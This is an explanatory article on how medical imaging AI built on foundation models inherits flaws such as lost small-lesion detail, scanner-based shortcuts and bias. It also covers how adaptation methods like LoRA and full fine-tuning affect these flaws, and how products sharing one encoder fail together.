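# How medical AI inherits flaws from foundation models and fails on new imaging equipment

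## Foundation models, fine-tuning and medical scanners

A foundation model is a large neural network that one team trains on broad data and many other teams then adapt to their own tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues introduced the term in a 2021 Stanford University report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They chose "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and serves as the base for others. In medicine, teams usually adapt a foundation model to one task, such as finding an injured spleen on a CT scan or estimating from a slide of tumour tissue how likely the cancer is to spread. The result is a clinical model.

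Developers work this way because labelled medical images are scarce. An expert has to look at each image and record what it shows, which is slow and expensive, and privacy rules limit who may share the result. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review of more than 150 studies, gives this scarcity as the main reason foundation models are attractive, since most of their training needs no labels. But the team that builds a clinical model rarely chose the foundation model's training data and often cannot inspect it. Outsiders cannot obtain the training data for eight of sixteen pathology models in one of the review's tables.

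Medical images also depend on the equipment and methods used to make them. Scanners produce images that differ in colour and sharpness, laboratories stain tissue differently, and hospitals replace their equipment. When equipment, settings or preparation change the images but the patients stay the same, the change is called an acquisition shift.

### From a breast tumour to a decision

Take a woman who has just had a breast tumour removed. Her doctors want to know how likely the cancer is to reappear in a distant organ, because that bears on how much further treatment she needs. Software that estimates this risk from a slide is already on the market in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device. In a letter of 4 May, FDA (2026) cleared one such program, ArteraAI Breast, which its maker, Artera (2026), describes as the first FDA-cleared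 tool of its kind for breast cancer. The details below about that program come from FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. (510(k) is the route by which a maker shows that a new device is equivalent to one already cleared.)

The laboratory fixes the tumour in formalin, embeds it in paraffin wax, cuts a very thin section and mounts it on glass. Unstained tissue is almost transparent, so a technician adds two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin, which turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. A scanner then photographs the whole slide at high magnification to produce a whole-slide image. ArteraAI Breast accepts images from two scanners, a Philips at 0.25 micrometres per pixel and a Leica at 0.26. At the Philips resolution, a piece of tissue 15 millimetres square becomes an image of 60,000 by 60,000 pixels, or 3.6 billion pixels.

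That is too much for a neural network to process at once, so pathology software generally cuts the image into tiles. At a common tile size of 224 by 224 pixels, our piece of tissue yields about 72,000 tiles. A network called an encoder converts each tile into an embedding, a list of perhaps 1,024 numbers. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning, but tiles with similar content get similar lists.

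A second, much smaller network, the slide-level classifier, turns the 72,000 embeddings into one answer. Nobody has labelled the individual tiles, so the only label available for training is what eventually happened to the patient. A common method gives each tile embedding $z_i$ a weight $a_i$, with all the weights adding up to one, and computes a weighted average for the slide, $s = \sum_i a_i z_i$. Training adjusts the weighting so that informative tiles count for more. A final formula, $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot s + b)})$, converts the average into a probability between 0 and 1. Training also sets the values of $w$ and $b$.

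To turn a probability into a decision, the developer sets a decision threshold, the score above which the software reports a positive. ArteraAI Breast combines image features with the patient's age, tumour size and lymph-node status into a raw score, then applies a single cut-off to split patients into High and Low risk. In a validation study of 1,271 patients, the estimated risk of distant spread within five years was 8.7% in the High group and 0.9% in the Low group.

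A small difference between scanners can also matter near the cut-off. To check reproducibility, three laboratories each scanned the same 50 samples on both the Leica and the Philips scanner, once a day on five days, giving fifteen scans per sample per machine. Nearly all samples stayed in one category throughout. But matching the results by sample number shows that three of the 50 had a different majority category on the Leica than on the Philips. One of them averaged 33.3 on the Philips, where 93% of its scans were High, and 29.3 on the Leica, where all were Low. Each of the three was borderline on at least one machine, and the study knowingly included borderline cases, so three in 50 is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary practice. Both scanners had been validated with this software, and one that had not been might do worse.

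### Pretraining without labels

The foundation model supplies the encoder in this chain. Its developers train the encoder by self-supervised learning, in which the training task is generated automatically from the data. For text, the classic version hides a word in a sentence and trains the network to predict it. One version for images hides patches of the picture. The encoder processes the visible patches, a small second network tries to reconstruct the hidden ones, and the training procedure adjusts the weights (the networks' internal numbers) to reduce the error. The developers then discard the second network and keep the encoder.

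Most recent pathology encoders use a different training method, DINOv2. It gives differently cropped and altered versions of the same tile to two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, and trains the student to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. After enough training, the network produces much the same embedding for a piece of tissue however it is cropped or recoloured, within the range of the alterations used in training. UNI, a widely used pathology encoder, was trained on about 100 million tiles from 100,000 slides. Virchow, another pathology encoder, was trained on 2 billion tiles from 1.5 million slides, all from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center.

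The network is trained without labels that identify tumours or show which differences between tiles come from the tissue and which from the equipment. If one laboratory's stain leaves a slight purple tint, the tint helps to predict a hidden patch from its neighbours, so the embedding can encode it along with the shapes of the cells. Random recolouring during training helps counter this, but only for the kinds of colour change that the developers thought to include.

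### Four ways to adapt a foundation model

Adaptation does need labels, but far fewer than training from nothing. The methods differ mainly in which weights they change.

With a **frozen encoder**, the foundation model's weights don't change. The developer computes the embeddings once and trains only a small classifier on them. In the simplest form, linear probing, the classifier is a single weighted sum, so for an embedding of 1,024 numbers it has just 1,025 weights to train. Slide-level classifiers like the one above are larger, but they are also trained on fixed embeddings. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* reports that pathology developers often freeze the encoder because a large network would overfit a small set of labelled slides, and because training the whole chain from tile to slide takes a lot of memory. The classifier can only use what the embedding contains, so it cannot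 recover a detail the encoder has dropped. It may also rely on any trace of the scanner that the encoder has kept. Such a trace becomes a shortcut feature when it predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease, for instance because the hospital whose scanner produces bluer images also treated sicker patients.

**LoRA**, short for low-rank adaptation, also keeps the original weights fixed, but adds new ones inside the network. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ of 1,024 by 1,024 weights, about a million. LoRA replaces $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ has 1,024 rows and 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows and 1,024 columns. The 8 is the rank, which developers can change. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together have 16,384 weights, 1.6% as many as $W$. Unlike a classifier added on top of the network, these weights change the embeddings.

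**Full fine-tuning** changes every weight, starting from the pretrained values. According to the review, it typically gives the best results on the task at hand but needs the most computing power and labelled data. It also gives the developer the most room to remove a flaw, though training may leave a flawed feature unchanged if it still helps on the training set.

**Distillation** trains a new, smaller model to reproduce a large model's outputs on a set of images. These outputs may be embeddings or probabilities. Training changes all of the small model's weights while the large model's stay fixed. The small model copies the large one's behaviour, which could include its mistakes, even though no weights are copied. The term also describes pretraining methods such as DINOv2, in which student and teacher develop together, but from here on it refers only to making a small model from a finished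 large one.

### Measures of accuracy

This example uses eight invented patients to define the experiments' measures. A model gave each patient a probability that their cancer would spread, and their doctors later found out whether it did.

| Patient | Predicted probability | Did the cancer spread? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | yes |
| 2 | 0.80 | yes |
| 3 | 0.70 | no |
| 4 | 0.60 | yes |
| 5 | 0.40 | no |
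| 6 | 0.30 | no |
| 7 | 0.20 | no |
| 8 | 0.10 | no |

With a decision threshold of 0.50, the model flags patients 1 to 4. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases (those where the cancer spread) that the model flags, which is three out of three, or 100%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases (those where the cancer did not spread) that it does not flag, which is four out of five, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are diseased, here three out of four. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, $2 \times 0.75 \times 1 / (0.75 + 1)$, or about 0.86. At a threshold of 0.75, the same model flags only patients 1 and 2, so specificity rises to 100%, sensitivity falls to 67% and F1 falls to 0.80.

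AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so it does not depend on a threshold. The table has three diseased and five healthy patients, which makes fifteen pairs. The model ranks all of them correctly except one, in which patient 3 scores above patient 4, so the AUC is 14/15, or 0.93. Because AUC depends only on ranking, it can stay high despite a serious fault. If a new scanner halved every score, the AUC would still be 0.93, but a threshold of 0.50 would flag nobody.

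A model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among many patients with a prediction of 30%, about 30% should turn out to have the disease. The eight predictions in the table average 50%, but the cancer spread in three of the eight patients (37.5%). The model therefore looks somewhat too pessimistic, though eight patients are far too few to rule out chance. Muneer, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging*, consider it a sign of hype when developers report only AUC or accuracy. They ask for calibrated probabilities and for results at thresholds that a clinic would use.

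### Products in use

Radiology has the clearest examples of foundation models inside cleared devices. FDA (2026) cleared a program from the Israeli company Aidoc on 7 January that checks CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis for eleven urgent conditions, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and injuries to the spleen. When it finds one, it alerts the hospital's specialists so they can read the scan sooner, but it does not make the diagnosis. An earlier Aidoc program, which FDA (2025) cleared on 30 May, checks for tears in the wall of the aorta. According to the summary of the 2026 clearance, both programs have modules "fine tuned from a locked foundation model". "Locked" means that the model does not continue learning after its release. The phrase does not specify which weights Aidoc changed.

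The test behind the 2026 clearance used 280 scans for each condition, from six American sites, and AUC ranged from 0.974 for small bowel obstruction to 1.00 for spleen injury. Aidoc also offers four alternative thresholds per condition. For an abscess in the abdomen or pelvis, the default threshold gives a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 95.7%, while the most sensitive setting gives 99.3% and 87.2%. These results are strong, but the test had two limits. It only included scans from machines by Canon, GE, Philips and Siemens, so it didn't measure performance on other manufacturers' machines. Also, about half the scans in each set showed the condition, which is far more than an emergency department sees. In the abscess set, the default threshold produced about 132 true alarms and 6 false ones. If only one scan in 50 showed an abscess, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce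 19 true alarms and about 42 false ones per thousand scans. A change in how common a disease is among the patients examined is called a prevalence shift, and it can greatly reduce precision (the share of alarms that are true) even when the images look the same as before.

Aidoc's *The First Comprehensive Foundation Model AI for Abdomen CT* presents the eleven conditions together with three that FDA had cleared before. One foundation model, CARE, covers all fourteen. From October 2026, US hospitals can bill Medicare, the public insurer for older people, for an extra payment when they use the eleven-condition program on eligible inpatients, according to Aidoc's announcement in Imaging Technology News, *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026). In September, FDA cleared chest X-ray software that locates lung nodules, collapsed lungs and other abnormalities,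 reportedly one of the first such products derived from a foundation model (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*).

### Two claims from 2021

Well before any of these clearances, Bommasani and colleagues made two statements that apply directly to such products. The better known one, in their abstract, is that all the adapted models downstream inherit the foundation model's defects. When many developers build on the same few models, any improvement to those models spreads quickly, but so does any fault, which makes the base a single point of failure. Elsewhere in the report, they write more cautiously that all AI systems "might inherit" the biases of a few foundation models, and the evidence they cite there is about social bias in language models. The stronger claim could be false if full fine-tuning overwrites a defect, or if the defect concerns something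 that a given clinical task never uses. A fair test would be to build the same clinical model on several foundation models, some with a known flaw and some without, and check whether the flaw appears in the results.

The other statement is in the report's healthcare section, under the heading "Extrapolation". Bommasani and colleagues write there that foundation models must adapt quickly to new experimental technologies, such as new assays (laboratory measurement methods) and new imaging techniques like high-resolution microscopy, and to new settings such as a new disease. They were writing about biomedical discovery, so applying the point to a hospital that buys a different slide scanner stretches it a little. They also presented this as a requirement and did not suggest that the models of 2021 met it. They gave no figure for "quickly", but one could measure it by counting how many newly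 labelled images a clinical model needs after a change of instrument before its sensitivity and specificity return to their old values.

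## How a flaw in the foundation model reaches the clinical model

A foundation model's encoder can cause a clinical model to fail in three ways. The embedding may lack a detail that the diagnosis depends on. It may contain irrelevant information, such as which scanner was used, that the classifier then uses as a shortcut. Or the hospital's images may be so unlike the pretraining images that their embeddings are unreliable. These problems need different repairs, but the claim that every adapted model inherits its foundation model's defects does not distinguish between them.

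### Details missing from the embedding

A classifier $g$ on a frozen encoder $f$ receives only the embedding. If a healthy X-ray $x_1$ and a diseased one $x_2$ have the same embedding, $f(x_1) = f(x_2)$, then every classifier gives them the same score, $g(f(x_1)) = g(f(x_2))$. More labels or a bigger classifier won't help. Two embeddings are rarely identical in practice, but they can be so close that noise hides the difference.

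*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for such pairs among ordinary photographs. The encoder under test was CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. A pair qualified if its cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP's embeddings but below 0.6 in those of an encoder trained with DINOv2. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so CLIP's embeddings of the two photographs were nearly alike, while the other encoder's differed much more.

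Small lesions are a clear medical example of the problem. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, tested five frozen encoders on X-rays from three large collections. All five were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, compute a list of numbers for each patch and combine these lists into one embedding of the whole image. They added faint marks or tiny blurred spots to half of the X-rays and trained a linear classifier to tell altered images from clean ones. AUC was between 0.500 and 0.524 when the classifier used the whole-image embedding, about what guessing would give. It was close to 1.0 when the classifier used only the numbers for the patches containing the mark, taken from the same run of the same encoder.

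The encoders had therefore registered the marks but lost them in the last step, when they summarised the image. RAD-DINO, one of the five, for example, divides an X-ray into 1,369 patches (37 by 37). If a nodule changes one patch, averaging over all of them shrinks the change to 1/1,369 of its size. Encoders usually compute a more elaborate summary than an average, but the two performed alike on the small blurred spots.

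The effect was similar but milder for real lesions. On 3,543 X-rases in which radiologists had drawn boxes around the abnormalities, AUC from the whole-image embedding was up to 0.243 lower for small lesions than for large ones of the same type. Using only the patches inside the box brought AUC to at least 0.899 for every encoder and lesion type. This is encouraging, but the box gave the classifier the lesion's position, which a person or another system would have to find first in a clinic. *Big, Bright, or Invisible* (2026) reports a similar weakness in 3D CT encoders. Linear classifiers on their whole-scan embeddings did little better than chance at recognising ground-glass nodules (which look like faint haze) and part-solid nodules.

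A developer can repair this kind of loss without changing the encoder's weights by giving the classifier the patch embeddings instead of the summary. Pathology software already does something similar, since it embeds each tile of a slide separately. If the detail disappears earlier in the network, the developer has to change the weights, which both LoRA and full fine-tuning can do.

Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, compared eight encoders on chest X-rays, first frozen with a linear layer on top, then with all weights trainable. One task was to outline a pneumothorax, a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall. The frozen encoders had Dice scores between 0.219 and 0.433, where 1 is a perfect overlap, even though the linear layer received patch embeddings. Fine-tuning all weights significantly improved seven of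 the eight, and the best reached 0.476. But a smaller network trained from scratch on the same X-rays reached 0.478, so pretraining gave no advantage on this task. Even the frozen encoders scored at least 0.890 when outlining the heart, which is large and has a clear edge.

Some detail is lost before the encoder processes the image. BiomedCLIP, which both teams tested, accepts images of 224 by 224 pixels. A typical calcification in the boxed X-rays is about 28 pixels across in an image 1,024 pixels wide, so it shrinks to about six. Fine-tuning cannot restore the lost detail. To keep it, the developer would need to use an encoder that accepts larger images or feed in the X-ray in pieces.

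### When the scanner predicts the diagnosis

An embedding can also contain too much information, such as which scanner took the image. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on embeddings of images from two scanners, A and B. Half of the training cases are positive. Scanner A produced 80% of the positive images and 20% of the negative ones, perhaps because it is in a cancer centre that sees sicker patients. The embedding identifies the scanner perfectly. It also contains one real sign of the disease, which is present in diseased patients as often as it is absent in healthy ones. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the sign is equally common on both scanners.

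Under these assumptions, the evidence from the sign and the evidence from the scanner simply add up, provided we measure both in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease). If the sign is right with probability $q$, then

$$\text{log-odds of disease} = \pm \ln\frac{q}{1-q} \pm \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}$$

The sign's term is positive when the sign is present, and the scanner's term is positive for scanner A. The scanner is worth $\ln 4$, or 1.39. A sign that is right 85% of the time is worth 1.73, and one that is right 75% of the time is worth 1.10. Converting the sums back into probabilities gives the output of the best possible classifier for this training set:

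| Scanner | Sign of disease | Predicted probability, sign right 85% of the time | Predicted probability, sign right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | present | 96% | 92% |
| A | absent | 41% | 57% |
| B | present | 59% | 43% |
| B | absent | 4% | 8% |

Suppose a hospital that has only scanner A installs the classifier, and half of its patients have the disease. With the 85% sign and a threshold of 50%, the classifier still flags all the patients who have the sign and only those patients. But its probabilities are wrong. For patients without the sign, it estimates a risk of 41%, when the true risk is 15%. If the hospital lowered the threshold to 40% to miss fewer cases, the classifier would flag everybody.

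With the 75% sign, the scanner affects the classifier's output more than the disease does. The classifier labels every patient at this hospital positive, so its specificity is zero. At a hospital with only scanner B, it would label every patient negative and miss every case.

The developer would not notice this by testing on more cases from the original mix. In those cases, predictions based on the scanner are right 80% of the time, more often than predictions based on the real sign, and the model has a good AUC of 0.88. At a hospital with one scanner, the AUC falls to 0.75, the same as using the sign alone.

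The problem comes from both the encoder and the developer's data. The encoder's embedding contained usable information about the scanner, and the training set linked that information to the disease. The developer can therefore fix the problem while keeping the encoder frozen. If half of the images in each class came from each scanner, the scanner's contribution would be $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$, and it would not affect the classifier's prediction. Counting each positive from scanner B and each negative from scanner A four times has the same effect, but it makes the classifier depend heavily on a few images. In this example, the embedding represents scanner and disease separately. If a change of scanner also shifts the numbers that represent the disease, balancing the training set may not be enough.

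Proportions like these occur in the pneumothorax data of Li and colleagues, where a chest tube is visible in 74% of the positive X-rays and 11% of the negative ones. Doctors insert the tube to treat a diagnosed pneumothorax, so the patients who most need an alert, those not yet diagnosed, don't have one. By the same calculation, a visible tube is worth 1.89, and a sign in the lung itself would have to be right about 87% of the time to outweigh it. Li and colleagues concluded from their subgroup analysis that the models used such shortcuts to classify images.

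### What LoRA and full fine-tuning can remove

Fine-tuning could in principle delete the trace from the embedding, even with a very small LoRA update. Suppose the trace is a single direction, given by a unit vector $u$, in the output of a layer with weight matrix $W$. Replacing $W$ with $(I - uu^\top)W$ removes that direction from the output and leaves the rest unchanged. The new matrix equals $W + BA$ with $B = -u$ and $A = u^\top W$, which is a LoRA update of rank 1. An update of rank 8 could remove eight such directions. A real trace may spread over many directions and layers and overlap with useful information, which would make it harder to remove.

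The scanner trace often remains even when the model has the capacity to remove it, because training changes the weights to reduce errors on the training set, and the trace helps do that. In the 75% case, deleting it would lower training accuracy from 80% to 75%. Full fine-tuning can change more of the model, but it will also tend to keep the shortcut as long as the shortcut improves accuracy on the training data.

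LoRA probably preserves more of an inherited flaw than full fine-tuning on the same data, but the evidence is indirect and comes from language models. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites experiments in which models adapted with LoRA stayed closer to their pretrained knowledge, while fully fine-tuned models fitted the new data more closely. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a comparison in which LoRA scored 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points lower than full fine-tuning on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. Neither result concerns a medical shortcut, and there still seems to be no direct test of LoRA on one.

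### Images unlike the pretraining data

Pretraining adjusts an encoder to produce useful embeddings for images like those in its training set. It doesn't determine what the embeddings of very different images should be. The classifier still returns a probability for these images because its formula accepts any list of numbers. The embedding of an image from an unfamiliar scanner could fall among those of tumour tissue by accident, and the classifier would then give the image a confident tumour score.

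CLIP again provides an example from outside medicine. In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP on photographs taken by blind and low-vision people. The models were on average 15 percentage points less accurate on these than on images from the web. The researchers also gave examples of the same weakness in three systems built on CLIP: an object detector, a program that outlines objects and the image generator DALL-E 2. This is the kind of inheritance the 2021 claim describes. In some scenarios, as few as five example images helped reduce the weakness.

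A frozen encoder is good enough if its embedding still separates healthy from diseased cases in the unfamiliar images. Even if both groups have moved together to a new place in the embedding, a classifier trained on some of the new images can tell them apart. If the groups are mixed together, the encoder has to change. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) makes the general point that training only a final linear layer cannot realign the encoder's internal representations to a shifted domain. LoRA and full fine-tuning can, but the training set has to include images of the new kind, because adding more images from the old scanner helps little.

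*Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) used photographs of faces and everyday objects to measure how many fine-tuning images it takes to overwrite a bias learned in pretraining. Its tasks used categories with two forms, such as blond and brown for "light hair". One network had learned only one form during pretraining, and a second network only the other. The researchers then fully fine-tuned both on 128 images, with the two forms equally common among the positive examples. The AUC on a given form was still 0.124 lower for the network that had not learned it in pretraining.

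They then made the unfamiliar form rare, at 10% of the positive images, and measured how far its share had to rise to close the gap. Raising it to 30% was enough in six of twelve tasks with 128 images and in eight of twelve with 1,024. In another test, networks had to recognise objects from homes around the world. A network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs mostly from richer countries, got 8.4% right, compared with 13.1% for one pretrained on more varied pictures. Raising the share of worldwide images among the 128 fine-tuning images from 10% to 20% lifted the ImageNet network's score to 21.7%. Meeting the 2021 demand for quick adaptation requires measurements like these, although images from slide scanners may behave quite differently from photographs of household objects.

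### Experiments on inherited bias

Three studies from 2022 and 2023 directly tested whether a learned bias survives adaptation, and their results seem to conflict. None used medical images.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, planted a bias in a network by adding a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet and training on the result. They then adapted the network to other image collections without yellow squares and measured how often adding the square to a test image turned a correct answer into a wrong one. When the encoder was frozen during adaptation, this happened consistently more often than with a network pretrained on clean pictures. Full fine-tuning weakened the effect, and several other network designs were even more robust after full fine-tuning. The number of dog pictures with a square made no clear difference to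 how strongly the bias carried over.

Next they tried to remove the bias by adding yellow squares at random to the new training images, so that the square no longer predicted anything. Full fine-tuning on these images removed the bias, but training only the last layer did not fully remove it. In the two-scanner example, a balanced training set removed the bias completely because the trace was separate from the sign of disease. Here the square probably also disturbed the features that the new layer needed.

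Salman and colleagues found that a more natural bias also persisted. The pretraining pictures showed people next to dogs but never next to cats. They then adapted the network using 485 pictures of cats and 485 of dogs, all without people. Whether they froze the encoder or trained the whole network, the presence of a person still strongly affected how well it told cats from dogs.

Wang and Russakovsky were more optimistic. They tested for inheritance by building the same classifier on several pretrained networks, one of them strongly biased. The biased network had learned to tell men from women, and the controls had learned to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. The researchers fully fine-tuned each network on 1,024 celebrity photographs to recognise one of eleven other attributes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, which is one minus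 specificity. The biased network produced more bias than the controls for four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes) but not for the other seven. Inheritance was more likely when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender, when it was hard to see, or when there were few training images. The choice of pretrained network stopped mattering at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags.

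Changing the composition of the training set also worked, without making the set larger. In an eye-bag task where women made up 20% of the people with eye bags, a classifier built on the self-supervised network MoCo had false positive rates for women and men that differed by 46 percentage points. Raising the share of women to 30% in the training set cut the difference to 27 points and left the AUC at 0.88. At 40%, the difference was 5 points and the AUC was 0.85.

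Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) reached a third answer using a language model. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, they fine-tuned RoBERTa to identify occupations from online biographies and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. They altered the pretrained model in several ways, from removing gender associations to skipping pretraining altogether. The final classifiers' biases hardly changed, apart from a modest drop in the typical bias on the Wikipedia task. However much gender association they removed, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". They concluded that most of the bias came from the fine-tuning data. Yet when they balanced the pronouns within each occupation, the biases stayed almost the same.

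Wang and Russakovsky attribute their disagreement with Salman and colleagues to frozen layers. That is only part of the answer, because in the cat-and-dog experiment the bias also survived full fine-tuning. It matters at least as much whether the new training images contain the misleading feature at all. Salman and colleagues give the mathematics for a linear classifier with weights $w$. For a training image $x$ with label $y$, the gradient of the error is

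$$(\sigma(w \cdot x) - y)\,x$$

where $\sigma(w \cdot x)$ is the predicted probability. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the matching entry of $x$. If one entry records the presence of a person and is zero in every training image, its weight never changes, however long the training lasts. Wang and Russakovsky's training sets contained both men and women, so training could correct the bias. So did the scattered yellow squares.

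This also explains a puzzling result on the Wikipedia comments. Steed and colleagues deleted every training comment that mentioned certain identity terms, such as "gay", hoping to remove the bias against them. In the pretrained model, the pattern of biases stayed nearly the same (a correlation of 0.93 with the original). Without pretraining, the correlation was 0.09. The deletion removed the only examples that could have corrected what RoBERTa learned earlier. The biographies fit this explanation less well, since both pronoun groups remained in the data. Steed and colleagues suggest that balancing the pronoun counts leaves the wording around the pronouns unchanged. For a developer worried about scanner B, the practical advice is to include its images from both diseased and healthy patients.

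More recently, *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) used chest X-rays to test a network trained on ordinary photographs. The network has 144 attention heads, components that weight the image patches when the network combines them. In 123 of 200 X-rays, one head concentrated on the top-left corner, where hospitals often stamp text. After full fine-tuning on X-rays, it still did so in 121 of those 123.

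So the feature survived, but its effect on diagnosis is unclear. When the researchers switched off this head in a separately trained X-ray classifier, 10 of the 200 predictions changed, and they changed no more often for the affected images than for the others. Switching off three suspect heads at once had a similar result. Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that other heads also carry the text information, but a classifier that did not use the text would have produced the same result. A better test would be to erase the text from the X-rays and count how many diagnoses change. They did erase the text, but report only the change in attention.

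The wider medical literature does not show which method is safest. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies, 473 of them with controlled comparisons, and found no consistent ranking of frozen encoders, small updates such as LoRA, and partial or full fine-tuning. About a quarter of the studies had confirmed validation on independent outside data. Only 10 reported calibration or uncertainty, so nearly all would have missed the wrong probabilities in the 85% example.

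### When several products share an encoder

If two products fail on different patients, each can serve as a check on the other. If both use one encoder, they may fail on the same patients. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure that divides the observed rate of joint failure by the rate that independent errors would produce. For $k$ products,

$$H = \frac{P(\text{all } k \text{ products fail on the same patient})}{P(\text{product 1 fails}) \times \dots \times P(\text{product } k \text{ fails})}$$

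Suppose two products each miss 10% of cancers. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same cancer 1% of the time. $H$ is 4 if both miss the same 4% of cancers, and 10 if they miss exactly the same ones.

Bommasani and colleagues expected any sharing to raise $H$, and sharing training data generally did. They trained classifiers to answer different questions about the same people. $H$ was usually higher when the classifiers had learned from the same individuals than when they had learned from separate samples of the same population, although the error rates were almost identical.

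Sharing a foundation model did not always make classifiers fail together more. The researchers built two classifiers to detect earrings and necklaces in celebrity photographs. As expected, the two failed together more when CLIP was a frozen encoder than when it was fully fine-tuned. But classifiers trained from scratch, which shared no pretrained weights, failed together most. The researchers suspect that these classifiers learned quirks of the celebrity dataset that CLIP's much broader pretraining suppressed. In the text experiments with RoBERTa, frozen encoders had the highest $H$. A method that changed less than 0.1% of the weights had about the same $H$ as full fine-tuning, so the share of weights left fixed does not reliably predict how much classifiers fail together.

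$H$ can also exceed 1 simply because some patients are hard to diagnose. For example, if one cancer in ten is hard to detect, and two unrelated products each miss half of the hard cancers and 5% of the easy ones, each product misses 9.5% overall. Both miss the same 2.7% of cancers, three times the 0.9% that independence predicts. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the more general point that how much agreement counts as excessive depends on the baseline one chooses for independence and on which models and cases one includes.

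*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) reports this pattern in commercial services for speech, text and images. On a set of spoken digits, the services of Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on 2.7% of recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%, so $H$ is almost 5. The paper also examines 656 photographs of skin lesions. Two AI models from different research teams failed together more often than they would if their errors were independent, and the excess was even larger for two dermatologists.

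Isolating the effect of a common base requires comparing related and unrelated models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using 349 language models that answered the same 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guesses. After allowing for accuracy, a shared architecture added about 8 percentage points to this agreement and a shared developer about 7. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

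The evidence for pathology encoders is indirect. *GAS-MIL* (2025) describes a method for combining several encoders in one slide classifier. Combining them improved results, so their weaknesses do not overlap completely. But on a collection of prostate biopsies, three encoders did about as well as six. A hospital that buys a second product as a safety check should therefore ask which encoder it uses. The hospital can also calculate $H$ on its own past cases and compare the result with $H$ for two products built on different encoders, since a value above 1 proves little by itself.

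## Mislabelled training data and unequal accuracy between patient groups

Yellow squares and eye bags are convenient test cases because researchers can see and count them. It is harder to spot wrong labels in the pretraining data, or information about a patient's sex or race encoded in an embedding. Researchers have measured the effects of both, but have found it harder to show how much of the harm comes from the foundation model and how much from the data used to adapt it.

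Wrong labels can harm a foundation model only if it learns from labels. Most recent pathology encoders, including UNI and Virchow, are trained without them. But PLIP, an older pathology model, learned from images on Twitter and the text posted with them, which may describe something the image doesn't show. Google's CXR foundation model learned from more than 800,000 chest X-rays, with disease labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports. The software can misread a report and assign the wrong label.

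*On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (Chen, Raj and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "catastrophic inheritance" for the harm that flaws in a foundation model's pretraining data do to the models developers later build on it. These flaws range from duplicated images to deliberate hidden manipulation. The term is rather dramatic for wrong labels, since the measured losses are often only a few percentage points.

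### Experiments with wrong labels

For *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models* (2024), Chen, Wang and colleagues pretrained the same networks repeatedly on ImageNet after changing 0, 5, 10, 20 or 30% of the labels to a random wrong category. At 5%, about 64,000 of the 1.28 million pictures had wrong labels. They also trained CLIP-style networks on up to 27 million captioned pictures, introducing errors by swapping captions between random pairs. They froze each encoder and trained linear classifiers on its embeddings for 14 new tasks, one of which used small image tiles of lymph-node tissue.

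The main finding about catastrophic inheritance is that the effect of mild noise depends on whether the training and test images for a task come from the same source. When they did, average accuracy rose slightly at 5 or 10% noise and fell with more. When they came from different sources, such as sketches for training and photographs for testing, accuracy fell steadily as noise increased.

Small amounts of label noise help only slightly. An object detector built on one of the encoders scored 38.5 out of 100 with clean pretraining labels, 38.6 with 5 or 10% noise and 37.9 with 30%. A difference of 0.1 could easily be chance, although the same pattern appeared with both network designs and both kinds of pretraining. The more practical worry is that developers would miss the problem in ordinary checks. On ImageNet itself, 5% noise lowered one network's accuracy only from 80.0% to 79.2%. A developer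 who then tried the encoder on a few familiar tasks would probably have been satisfied with it.

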